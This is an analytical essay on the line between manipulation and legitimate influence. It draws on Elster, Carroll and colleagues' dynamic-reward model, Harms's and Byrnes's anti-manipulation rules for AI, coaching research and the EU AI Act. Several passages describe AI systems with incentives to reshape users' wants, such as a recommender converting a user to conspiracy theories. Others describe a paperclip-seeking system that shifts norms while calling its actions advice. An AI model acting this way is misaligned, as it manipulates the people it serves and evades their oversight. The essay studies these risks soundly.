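Jon Elster discussed an older form of the problem in *Sour Grapes* (1983). In the fable, a fox who can't reach some grapes decides that they are sour. Elster used the term *adaptive preferences* for wants that people unintentionally adjust to fit what they can get. He used them to argue against utilitarianism. If only satisfied wants matter, the fox loses nothing by being kept from the grapes, and a government could make poor people better off by getting them to want less.

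Elster distinguished adaptive preferences from preferences that result from learning or from deliberate self-discipline, as when a Stoic works at wanting less. A taste acquired by experience tends to survive a change in the person's options, whereas an adaptive preference tends to reverse. This gives a rough test for the coach's timetable. After a year without 1,500-metre sessions, the runner may say she never much cared for the distance. If the coach moved the sessions to the evening and her interest came back, her indifference was probably adaptive.

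Adaptive preferences aren't always bad, and Donald Bruckner defended them in 2009. A runner with a ruined knee who comes to love swimming has no obvious reason to distrust this preference, even if it would fade once her knee healed.

The test can't settle the case of the medals because the coach taught her to love them without closing any options, so there are none to reopen.

### A model with changing wants

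An ordinary Markov decision process has one reward function. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, replace it with a family of them. Besides the usual states s and actions a, their *dynamic reward* process has:

- a set Θ of the target's possible cognitive states, which include whatever in her affects how she evaluates things, such as preferences, beliefs and moods;
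- transition probabilities T(s′, θ′ | s, θ, a), so that an action can change the target as well as the world; and
- a reward function R_θ(s, a, s′) for each θ in Θ.

Each R_θ scores every action, including actions taken while the target is in some other cognitive state. For example, a man can have firm views while sober about what his friends should do when he is drunk.

In the main example, a system decides at each step whether to show Bob conspiracy theories. If it does, he is a believer at the next step. If it doesn't, he is his usual self. Usual Bob gives 10 to being left alone and −100 to seeing the theories, even at times when he would believe them. Bob the believer gives 100 to seeing them and −100 to being left alone. Over three steps, starting with usual Bob, the totals are:

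| Whose wants decide | Never show the theories | Always show them |
|---|---|---|
| Bob's initial wants | 30 | −300 |
| Bob's wants at each step | 30 | −100 + 100 + 100 = 100 |
| Bob's final wants | 30 | 300 |

Carroll and colleagues call a process *normatively ambiguous* if no single policy is best under every set of wants the target could come to have. In this example, usual Bob and the believer disagree completely about which policy is best.

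Carroll and colleagues say that each of these standards roughly matches how an existing kind of AI system works. Wants at each step correspond to a recommendation system that learns from clicks as they happen, and final wants to a chatbot that learns from people's ratings of answers they have already read. Initial wants correspond to a system that learns someone's preferences once and then pursues them.

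Under the step-by-step standard, converting Bob is worthwhile only if the system has at least three steps. With two, converting him would score 0 and leaving him alone would score 20. More generally, suppose there are two sets of wants and the change from one to the other is certain and permanent. Carroll and colleagues prove that if the target's long-run average reward would be higher after the change than it could ever be without it, a long enough horizon makes the change optimal. However, shortening the horizon doesn't reliably remove the incentive to influence the target. Clickbait brings in clicks at once but loses the user's trust later, so the incentive to use it is strongest for a system that looks only one step ahead.

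The argument that the system should convert Bob if the numbers are right, because his later selves gain more than his first self loses, assumes that a point for one Bob is worth as much as a point for the other. If usual Bob could block the conversion by raising his objection to −1,000, the believer could raise his enthusiasm in reply, and neither would have a reason to stop.

### Eight standards

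Judging by Bob's initial wants protects him in the usual case. But if he started out believing the theories, the system would keep showing them to him, and it would convert him back if he ever stopped believing them.

An influencer that follows its target's initial wants may even have to change them. Carroll and colleagues adapt a case from Derek Parfit in which a man, also called Derek, wants above all to be a poet, whether or not it makes him happy. An assistant could motivate him to become one, but he will hate the life if it does. If the assistant follows his initial wants, it should push him into poetry and keep him there, even though he will be unhappy at every step.

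They compare eight standards in all. The table shows what each recommends for usual Bob and for Derek.

| Standard | Show Bob the theories? | Push Derek into poetry? |
|---|---|---|
| Initial wants | No | Yes |
| Wants at each step | Yes | No |
| Final wants | Yes | Yes, until the last step |
| The wants he would have had if the system did nothing | No | Yes |
| Wants at each step, with any change to them forbidden | No | No |
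| Present wants, looking one step ahead | No | Yes |
| One set of wants that the designer picks | Depends on the pick | Depends on the pick |
| No set of wants may rate the policy below doing nothing | No | No |

The last standard also rules out a policy if another permitted policy is better by one set of wants and at least as good by the rest. Apart from the designer's pick, only this standard and the ban on changing wants leave both men alone.

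The two cautious standards can also rule out influence that seems worth allowing. In another example, an artificial trainer could nudge Diana to exercise while she is tired and scrolling on her phone. When tired, she rates the nudge −100, but when energised she rates it 100, even for times when she is tired. These are the same numbers as Bob's, so under both standards the trainer doesn't nudge her. Carroll and colleagues find that roughly acceptable, because nudging her may be paternalistic. But the same caution would stop a teacher from winning over the boy who hates reading. They conclude that each of the eight standards either rewards some undesirable influence or forbids too much.

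Many people would object to the conspiracy theories but not to the nudge. If they are right, no formula that uses only the numbers in the model can give the correct answer in both cases. A critic could reply that the model is incomplete, since it doesn't record that the theories are false or that Diana could tell the trainer to stop. Carroll and colleagues doubt that designers could ever record everything relevant, but they suggest letting people evaluate changes in their own wants, as well as what happens before and after those changes.

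### What she would have wanted anyway

In 2024, Max Harms, who studies how to build AI systems that people can correct, proposed a rule against changing people's values. Under this rule, a system estimates what a person's values would be if it did nothing, and receives a penalty that grows with the gap between those values and the ones it expects its actions to produce. If the runner has a 20% chance of coming to care most about medals without a coach and an 80% chance with this one, the gap is 0.6.

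Harms called the rule a stopgap because it also penalises good influence. If a teacher's lessons on the history of athletics raise the chance to 50%, the gap is 0.3, even if the lessons are accurate and interesting. Byrnes (2026), in *Empowerment, corrigibility, etc. are simple abstractions (of a messed-up ontology)*, thinks the problem is worse, because even a plain fact can change what a person wants.

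Harms answered by distinguishing values from plans. Harms once meant to drive home through a small town but took a detour after learning that an accident had closed the road. The news changed the route but not the wish to get home, so the rule allows this kind of influence. A system that made Harms care more about pigs by telling intense stories about their suffering would break the rule. Byrnes accepted that the original criticism might have been overstated, but saw no way to build this distinction into the kind of system Byrnes studies.

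The distinction permits sharing directions and opening hours, but not all true information. If someone has never cared about pigs because he has never thought about how farms treat them, accurate stories about pigs could change what he wants. The rule would therefore exclude those stories and leave him ignorant.

It can also protect other manipulators. Suppose a rival coach is about to win the runner over, so she has an 80% chance of caring most about medals if nobody intervenes. A friend whose warning reduces that chance to 20% creates the same gap of 0.6 as the first coach did. Harms acknowledges this problem and suggests comparing her values only with what they would be if the system paused for a moment. But that baseline moves along with her, so a rule that only caps the change at each step allows years of praise, because no single training session changes her much.

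### What she would conclude on reflection

Byrnes also considers a more generous baseline, which is what the person would conclude by herself with unlimited time and good conditions for thinking. On this baseline, influence counts as counsel if it moves her towards those conclusions and as manipulation if it moves her away from them. An honest talk about pigs could then be counsel even if it changed her values completely.

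Philosophers have long used such imaginary judges. In 1952 Roderick Firth analysed moral judgements by appeal to an ideal observer who knows everything. In 2004 Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed that an AI should do what people would want if they knew more and thought faster. Carroll and colleagues object that no real person can reach these ideal states, so nobody can check what a person in one would say. Byrnes wonders whether such reflection has a definite result, since a person who thought for an unlimited time might go mad.

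The baseline also fails to account for the method of influence, since it sets only a direction. Irving lied to Tonya to keep her from going back to an abusive partner. If she would have decided on reflection to stay away, he moved her towards that decision, so his lie counts as counsel under this baseline.

A commenter on Byrnes's post describes a more practical version, which the commenter tentatively attributes to the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit. The system considers every action it might take and the target's future selves that would result from each one. It takes an action only if all those selves, taken together, would approve. For example, an advertisement might be so persuasive that anyone who sees it wants to fill the world with paperclips. The future self who saw it would be delighted with the result, but most of the target's future selves never saw it and would hate the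 result, so the system doesn't show it to her. This avoids the circularity because the approval no longer comes only from the self that the influence created.

Averaging over a person's possible future selves doesn't remove the designer's discretion, as the commenter's own example shows. Suppose the system could give someone experiences that change how much she cares about cats compared with dogs. If the experiences favouring each animal are equally strong and equally likely, the average of her future views matches her present one. Now suppose the only available experience moves her 1 unit towards cats. If half of her imagined futures include it, the average moves by 0.5, and if a tenth include it, by 0.1. The designer has to choose that share and can't base the choice on what she wants, because that is what the calculation is supposed to determine.

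### Judging how the change came about

Another approach is to judge how the target's wants are changed rather than the wants that result. Ammann, in *Value Malleability and its implication for AI alignment*, argues that values are malleable, that some changes in them are legitimate and others are not, and that AI systems should neither cause illegitimate changes nor prevent legitimate ones. The requirement not to prevent legitimate changes separates this view from the cautious standards, which treat preventing a change as harmless.

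Ammann compares two people who come to love jazz. Daniel falls asleep at a concert but suspects he is missing something, so he spends weeks listening until he loves it. Elsa joins a cult that reveres jazz and uses drugs and psychological pressure to make its members love it. They end up with the same taste, so the difference between the cases must lie in how they acquired it. Ammann suggests that it depends on how far the person directed the change and could have slowed, stopped or redirected it. A third character, Finley, gets hooked on jazz through videos that a recommendation system keeps recommending. Ammann places Finley between Daniel and Elsa. Nobody forced Finley to watch the videos, but the company designed the system to make money, and the system may encourage compulsive viewing.

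This explains the examples well, but being able to stop isn't always enough. One critic described a pill that makes a person 1% more like a mass murderer and comes with a million dollars. Someone who takes the first pill for the money is then slightly more willing to take the second, and so on. He chooses every step and could stop at any time, but each pill weakens his reasons for stopping.

Abram Demski, in a comment on Byrnes's post, starts from Bas van Fraassen's reflection principle, which says how a person's present beliefs should relate to her future ones:

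P_now(X | P_later(X) = p) = p.

Under the reflection principle, someone who learns that she will be 80% sure of something next year should be 80% sure of it now. The principle fails when she expects to be drunk, forgetful or the victim of gaslighting. Demski calls a change of opinion legitimate if it respects the principle, and he thinks the idea extends to changes in wants. For example, many people refuse heroin although they know they would enjoy it and want more, because they don't trust what they would want after taking it. By the same test, the man with the pills would refuse the first one if he could foresee where they led.

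But a person's advance judgment of a change can be prejudiced. A man who has learned to despise foreigners may refuse to trust the views he would form by living among them. By this standard, his distrust would make the change illegitimate, though most people would say it was good for him. Demski grants that what makes a change legitimate is still a big question and expects a complicated answer.

### Whether there is a line at all

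Stuart Armstrong doubts that anyone can draw a sharp line between explanation and manipulation. Even a well-meaning expert has to simplify, leave things out and stress some points over others, and a skilled manipulator does the same. Truthfulness doesn't distinguish them, because a manipulator can mislead people by choosing the order of true statements. Armstrong thinks the only remaining difference is whether the listener ends up with a better understanding. But an explainer who tries to improve the listener's understanding is also trying to produce a particular state of mind.

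Better understanding may not be enough either, as an example from one of Armstrong's critics shows. In a version adapted to the runner, she thinks a season at 1,500 metres would be worth 1 to her and a season at 5,000 metres would be worth 2, but the true values are ½ and ⅔. A coach who wants her to switch to the 1,500 shows her accurate figures for only the 5,000. She lowers that estimate to ⅔ and switches to the 1,500, which she still thinks is worth 1. Her beliefs are more accurate than before, but she has made a worse choice.

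The line between manipulation and explanation can be blurred and still separate clear cases. Armstrong agrees that extreme manipulation differs from explanation and that one could ban particular practices. Such a line is often good enough between people, but it is less reassuring if a powerful system searches for the most effective influence the rules allow, since that search will tend to end in borderline cases.

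Byrnes thinks the distinction rests on a mistake. People ordinarily trace an action back to someone's free will, which they picture as having no causes of its own. If Bob lies to Ahmed about what a button does and Ahmed presses it, they trace the action to Bob's will and call it manipulation. But all wants have causes, such as hormones, upbringing and what other people say. The better an influencer can predict how a person will respond, the harder it becomes to identify any want as simply that person's own.

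Byrnes adds that people call influence "manipulation" partly because they dislike it. Dale Carnegie's *How to Win Friends and Influence People* would have sold fewer copies if its title had used "Manipulate" instead of "Influence". A system that wanted paperclips and also wanted not to manipulate anyone might therefore shift people's norms gradually while classifying everything it did as helpful advice. Byrnes tentatively concludes that manipulation has no precise definition that would be useful in designing such a system.

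Several commenters on Byrnes's post reply that the relevant concepts don't require uncaused choices. A thermostat controls the temperature because it acts to reduce the gap between the actual and set temperatures, whatever caused the setting. One can likewise define deception as predictably giving another agent false beliefs and benefiting when that agent acts on them. Another commenter describes the will as an appetite for what a person's reason presents as good. The will has causes, but an action is still the person's own if it comes about through her own grasp of her reasons. Manipulation differs from counsel in that it distorts this grasp instead of improving it.

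These replies succeed against the claim about free will. Neither compatibilist accounts of freedom nor Noggle's and Renzo's definitions of manipulation require an uncaused will. Byrnes largely accepts that precise concepts can overlap with the confused ones, and says that the argument rests mainly on the failure of the proposed definitions.

The replies are weaker on that point. The definition of deception covers Ahmed and the button, but not a person whose wants change because of carefully chosen truths. The account of the will covers her, but only if it includes a standard for what is really good. It needs that standard because, as another commenter points out, a sincere conspiracy theorist also thinks he is helping people see clearly.

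One could tell the system not to influence the target in any way that she would consider manipulation. She could also ask it to report doubtful cases so that she can object. This would rule out many cases of manipulation. But if the system has its own reasons for wanting a certain result, it can look for a way to get it that she wouldn't consider manipulation. Over time, it may also change what she considers manipulation.

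### The runner and her medals

Suppose that when the runner joined, she valued a season of running for pleasure at 6 and a season of chasing medals at 2. Once she loves medals, she values a season of chasing them at 8. If the change takes one season, four seasons of chasing medals under this coach score 8 by her original wants, 2 + 8 + 8 + 8 = 26 by her wants in each season, and 32 by her final wants. Four seasons without him would score 24 by all three measures, because her wants would not have changed. The coach therefore leaves her worse off only when judged by her original wants.

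Comparing her with who she would have been without him shows that he changed her, but a friend's true stories about the Olympics might have changed her just as much. Ideal reflection may not settle the matter either, because her earlier self, who joined for fun, and her present self, who loves medals, could both think calmly for years and reach different conclusions.

If the process is what matters, we need to know whether his praise depended on her competing. If he was just as warm when she skipped a championship to jog with friends, she could have gone back to running for fun at any point, and her love of medals looks much like Daniel's love of jazz. If he went cold whenever she ran for fun, going back would have meant losing the attention she had come to depend on, and she may have stopped wanting to run for fun for the same reason the fox stopped wanting the grapes.

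## What separates guidance and coaching from control

If the runner's coach did something wrong, knowing what it was doesn't tell another coach how to do better. Teachers, parents, coaches and doctors are supposed to change what people do, so a rule against manipulating or dominating anyone doesn't describe most of their job. Philosophers and psychologists have proposed several positive tests for good influence, each of which suits some of these roles better than others.

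### Helping the target with her own plans

One obvious test is whether the influence serves the target's ends or somebody else's. London and Heidari (2023), in *Beneficent Intelligence*, turn this into a formal account of assistance. They wrote it for AI systems, but it also fits people. It builds on the "capability approach" of Amartya Sen and Martha Nussbaum, which judges how people are doing by what they are able to do and be, and not by what they own. For any one person, the main symbols are:

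- x, her resources, including information, which she picks from a set X;
- c, her characteristics, such as strength and skills;
- s, the social conditions she lives in, such as transport and customs;
- f, a way of using what she has, which she picks from a set F;
- b = f(x; s, c), the resulting bundle of things she does and is;
- Q, her freedom, meaning all the bundles she could reach; and
- v(b), a list of scores for b, one for each of her considered life goals.

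London and Heidari keep the scores separate to avoid assuming that a person can trade every part of her life against every other. One bundle beats another only if it scores at least as well on every goal and better on at least one. M(Q, v) is the set of bundles in Q that no other bundle in Q beats. These are the plans she may have reason to pursue.

Influence changes Q into a new set, Q′. It assists her if:

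1. for every b in M(Q, v), Q′ contains a bundle at least as good as b on every goal; and
2. for at least one such b, Q′ contains a bundle that beats it.

Influence can also assist her by improving basic capabilities such as health. London and Heidari think any permissible influence must meet the first of these two conditions. It must also leave her able to live above a minimum level of the basic capabilities, if she could do so before.

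Suppose the runner has two goals, good results and enjoyment. The 5,000 metres scores (6, 4), the 1,500 scores (4, 6), and jogging alone scores (2, 5). Jogging is not in M, because the 1,500 beats it on both goals. A coach assists her if his training plan raises the 5,000 to (7, 4) and leaves the 1,500 alone. If his timetable rules out the 1,500, he isn't assisting her, even if his extra attention raises the 5,000 to (9, 5), because none of her remaining options matches the 1,500's 6 for enjoyment. She might think the better results are worth the lost enjoyment, but he can't decide that for her.

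This is too strict as a rule about what is permissible. A teammate who outruns her for the last 1,500-metre place in the squad also takes away one of her best plans. London and Heidari accept that officials sometimes have a right to coerce people, and they would need a similar exception for fair competition.

They define the bad alternatives to assistance in the same terms:

- In *paternalism*, the influencer brings about what he thinks is best for her.
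- In *coercion*, he restricts her options by force, or threatens to make her worse off, without having a right to.
- In *deception*, he gets her to choose what he prefers by shaping the information she has.
- In *exploitation*, he steers her towards whatever brings him or a third party material gain, regardless of M. He need not lie or threaten, if the terms are unfair.
- In *domination*, he has enough power over her information or circumstances that she does what he wants, however it relates to her values.

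London and Heidari regard the first four as forms of domination, except that paternalism is sometimes justified. In a case they adapt from Alan Goldman, a woman who wants the uptown train is so absorbed in talking with a friend on the platform that she boards the downtown one, and he drags her off. He is justified because he knows what she would choose by her own values, she is unaware of a fact that would change her choice, he has no time to tell her, and a tug on the arm is a minor imposition compared with taking the wrong train. He would not have been justified if he had stopped the whole train, or if she had changed her plans and boarded it on purpose.

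The test works best for doctors and others who deal with competent adults. In London and Heidari's example, a relative installs a monitoring system for an older person who values privacy above safety. The relative means well but is serving his own idea of her good, as would a doctor who talked her into it. Their model covers only adults who can make their own decisions, so it leaves out parents of small children and most schoolteachers. It also holds v fixed, so the coach who taught the runner to love medals can truthfully say that medals are now part of the plan that is best by her values.

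Their definition of domination also differs from the republican one because it requires the target to end up acting on the influencer's goals. Under it, a kindly master who wanted only what his slave wanted would seem to be assisting the slave. To object to the master's position, one has to add the republican demand that people be able to contest power or leave.

### Agreement before and approval afterwards

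In medicine, the usual test is consent. A patient's informed agreement is a large part of what separates surgery from assault. In *SHAPE*, a framework for judging influence, Bezou-Vrakatseli, Brückner and Thorburn (2023) suggest that consent also separates strenuous exercise from forced labour. People can also agree in advance to be stopped. London and Heidari describe a man who expects to get drunk and installs software that blocks his messages unless he can do some simple maths. They find this acceptable because he set it up himself and the restriction is short and narrow.

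Consent covers only what the person had in mind. When the runner joined, she agreed to hard sessions and perhaps some shouting, but not to a change in her reasons for running.

Small children can't consent to much. In a 1972 article on paternalism, Gerald Dworkin suggested that parents rely on "future-oriented consent", a bet that the child will later see the wisdom of the restrictions. On this view, a parent may make a six-year-old brush her teeth if she will be glad of it at twenty.

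But an influencer can get the target's approval by conditioning her to give it. Elsa, for example, is grateful to the jazz-revering cult she joined. Bernard Williams proposed that people's acceptance of a justification shouldn't count if it was produced by the coercive power it is meant to justify. This stops the cult from using Elsa's gratitude to justify itself, but extending the principle to gentler influence would also discount the approval of the boy whose teacher got him to love reading.

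A better approach is to look at the conditions in which the target approves. The boy's approval is good evidence if he knows how his teacher won him over, has tried other ways of spending an afternoon, and would lose nothing by saying that she wasted his time. The runner's approval is weaker evidence if her coach would turn cold if she said anything else. These conditions still aren't proof, because the man whose wife secretly implanted his dislike of dogs could meet all of them.

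### Following someone who knows better

On Joseph Raz's "service conception" of authority, from *The Morality of Freedom* (1986), the normal way to show that one person has authority over another is to show that the second would comply better with the reasons that already apply to her by treating his directions as binding than by weighing those reasons herself. This account does not depend on her approval. His directions should reflect her reasons and not his convenience.

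Suppose a patient working from a leaflet would choose the right dose of a drug 60% of the time, and her doctor would choose it 90% of the time. She will be right 90% of the time if she always takes the dose he orders, but 60% of the time if she obeys him only when she already agrees, because then she always takes the dose she would have chosen herself. This is why Raz thinks that the directions of a legitimate authority should replace the target's weighing of the reasons, instead of being one more thing to weigh.

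Raz later added that one person has authority over another only in matters where getting the right answer is more important than deciding for oneself. The doctor has authority over the dose, but not over whether his patient should give up mountain walking for two more years of life. A coach can have authority over weekly mileage, but hardly over whether to run for medals or for pleasure. A teacher can have authority over the order in which pupils learn things. Parents have a lot of authority over a toddler, and less each year as the child's judgement catches up with theirs.

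Stephen Darwall objects that knowing better doesn't give anyone a right to command. If a brilliant investor could double a stranger's savings, the stranger would be foolish to ignore him but wouldn't owe him obedience. This seems correct, and it suggests that Raz's test shows when the target has reason to defer, but not when the influencer may demand deference. The test also doesn't settle which methods the influencer may use. For example, a doctor who is always right about doses still may not secretly put the drug in his patient's tea.

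An influencer can also pass the test by making the target worse at deciding. If the runner judges her training load correctly 60% of the time and her coach does so 70% of the time, his claim to authority is weak. If years of obeying him reduce her accuracy to 30%, his claim looks much stronger, even though his own accuracy is still 70%.

### Help that fades

Good teaching differs from control in that the teacher steps back as the learner improves. In 1976 David Wood, Jerome Bruner and Gail Ross used the term "scaffolding" to describe how a tutor helped small children build a pyramid from wooden blocks by handling the parts that were beyond them. Wood's later work added the rule that a tutor should give more help after the learner fails and less after she succeeds.

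One can test whether support has left the target more capable by taking it away. Suppose the runner misjudges her lap times by 4 seconds when she runs alone, and by 1 second when her coach calls out the times. If her error when running alone falls to 2 seconds after a season with him, he has taught her something, but if it rises to 6, he has replaced a skill she used to have. Someone who watched only the laps with called times would see an error of 1 second in both cases.

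In London and Heidari's notation, such a skill belongs to c, which people can change through practice but can't choose at the moment of decision. London and Heidari also warn that relying on an AI system for something important makes a person vulnerable to its faults.

However, some good help is permanent, such as insulin for a patient with type 1 diabetes. The World Health Organization defines assistive technology as products that "maintain or improve" a person's functioning and independence, and maintaining them is surely enough for help to be good. A more reasonable test is that help should not leave the target less able to manage without it than she would otherwise have been, unless she chooses that. A doctor who prescribes insulin passes this test, but a parent who still ties a healthy ten-year-old's shoes fails it, because the child would otherwise have learned to tie them.

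Influence that has become unnecessary isn't always good, either. A cult's best recruiter needs no supervision, and the runner now chases medals without being praised. In cases like these, the influencer can stop because he has succeeded in changing what the person wants. The test is therefore better suited to influence over people's abilities than over their wants.

### Leaving the conclusion open

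An adviser might avoid steering the target by having no preference about the target's decision. Genetic counsellors have traditionally tried to work this way, explaining to a couple what a test result means without favouring either having a child or not having one. The strictest version of this standard requires the influencer to be equally content with every conclusion the target might reach.

A maths teacher wants her pupil to conclude that ½ + ⅓ is ⅚. If he writes ⅖, she works out that he has added the tops and the bottoms, draws him a cake, and tries again until he understands. If she didn't care which answer he reached, she would have no reason to look for the mistake, and her explanations would be much worse.

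The test can allow for this if the teacher's target depends on the truth. If ⅖ had been the right answer, she would have steered him to ⅖. A salesman who would recommend the same car to anyone, whatever the facts, fails the test. A sincere conspiracy theorist also fails if no evidence could change his mind. Klenk's test concerns why the influencer chose his method, whereas this one concerns whether he settled on the conclusion regardless of the evidence.

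Some choices have no right answer apart from what the target cares about. If two cancer treatments offer similar survival but different side effects, a doctor should be content with either choice, but not with a meningitis patient refusing antibiotics because she has confused them with something else. It would be appalling for a parent to be indifferent when their child is about to run into the road. A coach may care a great deal whether a runner warms up, but should care much less whether she races over 1,500 or 5,000 metres.

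### What research on coaches has found

Sports psychologists have studied a similar contrast for decades, mainly within *self-determination theory*, which holds that people do best when they feel autonomous, competent and connected to others. *Autonomy support in sport and exercise settings* (Mossman, Slemp and colleagues, 2022) describes an *autonomy-supportive* coach as one who offers choices, gives reasons for tasks and limits, acknowledges athletes' feelings, and avoids using rewards and punishments to make them comply. A *controlling* coach uses pressure to impose ways of thinking and behaving.

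Researchers usually measure autonomy-supportive and controlling coaching by questionnaire. On a common scale for autonomy support, athletes rate statements such as "I feel able to share my feelings with my coach". According to *Examining the psychometric properties of the Controlling Coach Behaviors Scale*, controlling coaching has four dimensions: controlling use of rewards, intimidation, excessive personal control, and negative conditional regard, as when a coach goes cold toward an athlete who disappoints him.

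Mossman and colleagues combined 131 samples with 38,844 participants. After they corrected for measurement error, autonomy support had these correlations with other things (on a scale from −1 to 1):

| Measure | Correlation with autonomy support |
|---|---|
| Athletes' sense of autonomy | 0.56 |
| General well-being | 0.48 |
| Motivation from enjoyment or personal values | 0.39 |
| Performance and achievement | 0.21 |
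| Motivation from guilt, shame or self-esteem | 0.16 |
| Motivation from rewards and punishments | −0.01 |
| Burnout | −0.27 |
| Controlling behaviour by the coach | −0.37 |

The correlation with performance, 0.21, is small and accounts for only about 4% of the variation. But it is positive, which counts against the view that respecting athletes' choices hurts their results. The correlation with controlling behaviour is far from −1, so many coaches presumably respect athletes' choices in some ways and control them in others. The associations were about equally strong in individualist and collectivist countries, though fewer of the samples came from collectivist ones.

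About 76% of the studies measured everything at one time, so they can't show what caused what. Motivated athletes may prompt their coaches to behave better, and happy ones may rate their coaches generously. The scales also overlap. Autonomy support correlated at 0.86 with the coach's support for athletes' sense of connection, and at 0.76 with support for their sense of competence. So it is hard to tell whether athletes benefit from having choices or from having a kind and competent coach.

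Trials are better evidence of cause, but few exist. Tzioumakis, Tessier and colleagues (2026), in *Effect of a theory-based coach education program*, randomly assigned 68 youth football coaches in four European countries to a workshop of about six hours or to a control group. They filmed each coach's training sessions at three points in the season. Raters who didn't know who had attended the workshop scored the coaches' behaviour from 0 to 3.

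In the fitted model, the two groups were equally autonomy-supportive before the workshop. A month afterwards, the trained coaches scored 0.46 points higher, but near the end of the season the difference had shrunk to 0.29. By the end, they were also about 0.3 points less controlling than the others, though this result narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.06). So a short course can change how coaches behave, but part of the change wears off. The trial did not measure whether the players benefited.

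A larger trial did include athletes. Ntoumanis, Gucciardi and colleagues (2018), in *An Intervention to Optimize Coach Motivational Climates*, planned to compare anti-doping training that taught coaches a supportive style with training that only gave them information. The project's report, *An Intervention To Assist Coaches To Optimize Coach Motivational Climates*, describes mixed results. Many participants already reported close to the best possible answers, such as very low willingness to dope, which left little room for improvement. Nearly half had dropped out by the last round.

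This research can help a coach choose between styles, but it can't show whether an athlete's wants are her own. The questionnaires record whether she feels that her actions come from herself, and a thoroughly conditioned athlete may feel that strongly. The theory has a favourable term, "integrated regulation", for motivation by a value that began outside the person and now fits her other values. The runner's love of medals could well qualify. If her coach used praise as a reward and coldness as a penalty, the best evidence against him would come from the scale for controlling behaviour.

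According to *The Effects of a Web-Based Need-Supportive Intervention for Physical Education Teachers*, a teacher can support pupils' autonomy while keeping discipline and staying fully involved. Supporting autonomy therefore does not mean letting pupils do as they please, though teachers sometimes worry that it does. Under Mossman and colleagues' description, a coach who sets a limit and explains it still counts as supportive.

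### A list of warning signs

Bezou-Vrakatseli and colleagues start from the opposite end. They regard influence as acceptable unless something makes it wrong, and they collected the usual objections for people who design algorithms. The initials of their five headings spell SHAPE:

- *Secrecy*: the target isn't fully aware of the intent or the means.
- *Harm*: the influence causes harm.
- *Agency*: it removes options, attaches costs or offers to them, happens without consent, bypasses reason, or is impossible to resist.
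- *Privacy*: it relies on personal information that she assumed nobody would use in this way, or on mass surveillance.
- *Exogeneity*: it puts other people's interests ahead of hers, or gives one group power over another.

Several of these are the positive tests stated in the negative. Exogeneity corresponds to London and Heidari's question of whose plan the target is following, and consent is on both lists. Privacy is missing from the positive tests. A coach who secretly read a runner's diary to learn what encourages her might help her towards her own goals and leave her a better judge of pace, but she would have good reason to be furious. The SHAPE list, however, has no entry for failing to teach. A coach could keep a runner dependent on him for ten years without removing an option, lying or harming her in any obvious way.

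Each heading also has innocent examples. Surgeons cause harm, salaries are conditional offers, and students who follow a set curriculum give up some agency in order to learn. Bezou-Vrakatseli and colleagues therefore say only that influence with these features "might be unethical". They suggest that designers use the list to note where each concern arises in their product. This is a sensible way to find problems, but the list has no weights, so designers can't use it to decide what to do when avoiding one problem creates another.

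### When the tests disagree

The positive tests conflict as well. The table applies them to a teacher, a parent, a coach and a doctor.

| Influence | Serves the target's own plans | Agreement | Influencer knows better | Target more capable | Conclusion left open |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A teacher drills a boy who hates reading until he loves it | Unclear, as his values are still forming | Afterwards | Yes | Yes | No |
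| A father does his grown-up daughter's tax return every year because she asks him to | Yes | Beforehand | Yes | No | Yes |
| The coach teaches the runner to love medals | Not by her original values | Afterwards | Doubtful | Yes, as a racer | No |
| A doctor hides a stroke patient's slow progress so that she keeps exercising, as she once asked him to | Yes | Beforehand | Yes | Yes | No |

The father who does his daughter's taxes fails one test, but this hardly matters because she could learn to do them herself or pay an accountant. It would matter more if only he could do them and he began to expect favours in return.

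The doctor's case is adapted from Bezou-Vrakatseli and colleagues' example of a robot therapist that disguises patients' true progress. The patient's earlier request is the main reason to excuse the doctor. Without it, he would fail London and Heidari's conditions for justified paternalism, even if he had the same knowledge and she made the same recovery. He had plenty of time to tell her the truth and chose not to, because he expected her to give up.

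The teacher and the coach have similar rows, though most people would approve of the teacher and have doubts about the coach. The rows differ most clearly on who knows better. That difference holds only if the boy had good reason to read even while he hated it and the runner had no comparable reason to want medals, which none of the tests establishes. Someone who thinks competitive ambition is as valuable as literacy would write "yes" in both rows, and would then have to look at how the coach used his praise.

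The order of priority also depends on the target. A parent can reasonably put a six-year-old's growing abilities ahead of her agreement, since there is little she can yet agree to. A doctor with a competent adult patient has to put her agreement first, even when he is sure that acting without it would make her healthier.

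## How the definitions fare in law and in tests of AI systems

Lawmakers and researchers have to choose a definition in advance and apply it to people they will never meet, so they can't weigh conflicting definitions case by case, as someone judging a single coach or doctor can. The European Union chose a definition for its AI Act, and several research groups have chosen their own to measure how AI systems influence people and other AI systems.

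### The European ban

Article 5(1)(a) of the Act bans AI systems that manipulate people in certain ways. In its guidelines, the European Commission divides the ban into four conditions, all of which have to hold:

1. Someone places an AI system on the market, puts it into service or uses it.
2. The system employs subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques.
3. These techniques aim to distort people's behaviour materially, or have that effect. They appreciably impair people's ability to make an informed decision, so that people decide something they would not otherwise have decided.
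4. The distorted behaviour causes significant harm to someone, or is reasonably likely to.

A company that breaks the ban risks a fine of up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

The second condition draws on several philosophical accounts. Subliminal techniques bypass the target's deliberation, and deceptive ones give the target false or misleading information. The Commission interprets "purposefully manipulative" techniques as those that objectively aim to influence people in a way that undermines their autonomy. People may notice such a technique and still be unable to resist it, so the ban can cover guilt trips, which definitions based on hidden influence miss. No human has to intend the manipulation, since a system may learn it in training. Klenk reached a similar result by replacing intentions with functions.

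The fourth condition excludes the most. Suppose the runner's coaching app hides her rival's poor form so that she starts slowly. The app misleads her and changes her tactics, but a lost race is not significant harm. The Commission gives the example of a well-being chatbot that leads users to exercise without rest or water. The ban applies if some users are likely to follow its advice and suffer heart attacks, even if the provider only meant to keep people healthy. It would probably not cover a chatbot that used the same methods but caused nothing worse than bruises.

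A harm threshold makes sense for a ban with such large fines. But the Commission doesn't use it to define manipulation, and describes some systems as manipulative even though they fall outside the ban. The ban also doesn't cover power that nobody uses. An app that could drop the runner from the team at will, but never has, isn't using a technique that the ban could apply to.

### Undefined terms

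In *Strengthening the EU AI Act*, Franklin, Tomei and Gorman (2023) complained that a June 2023 draft of the Act left its central terms undefined. Part of their complaint is out of date. For example, the draft's ban on exploiting people's vulnerabilities referred to "personality traits", while the final version covers only age, disability and social or economic situation. But the Commission acknowledges that the final Act still does not define subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques, or significant harm.

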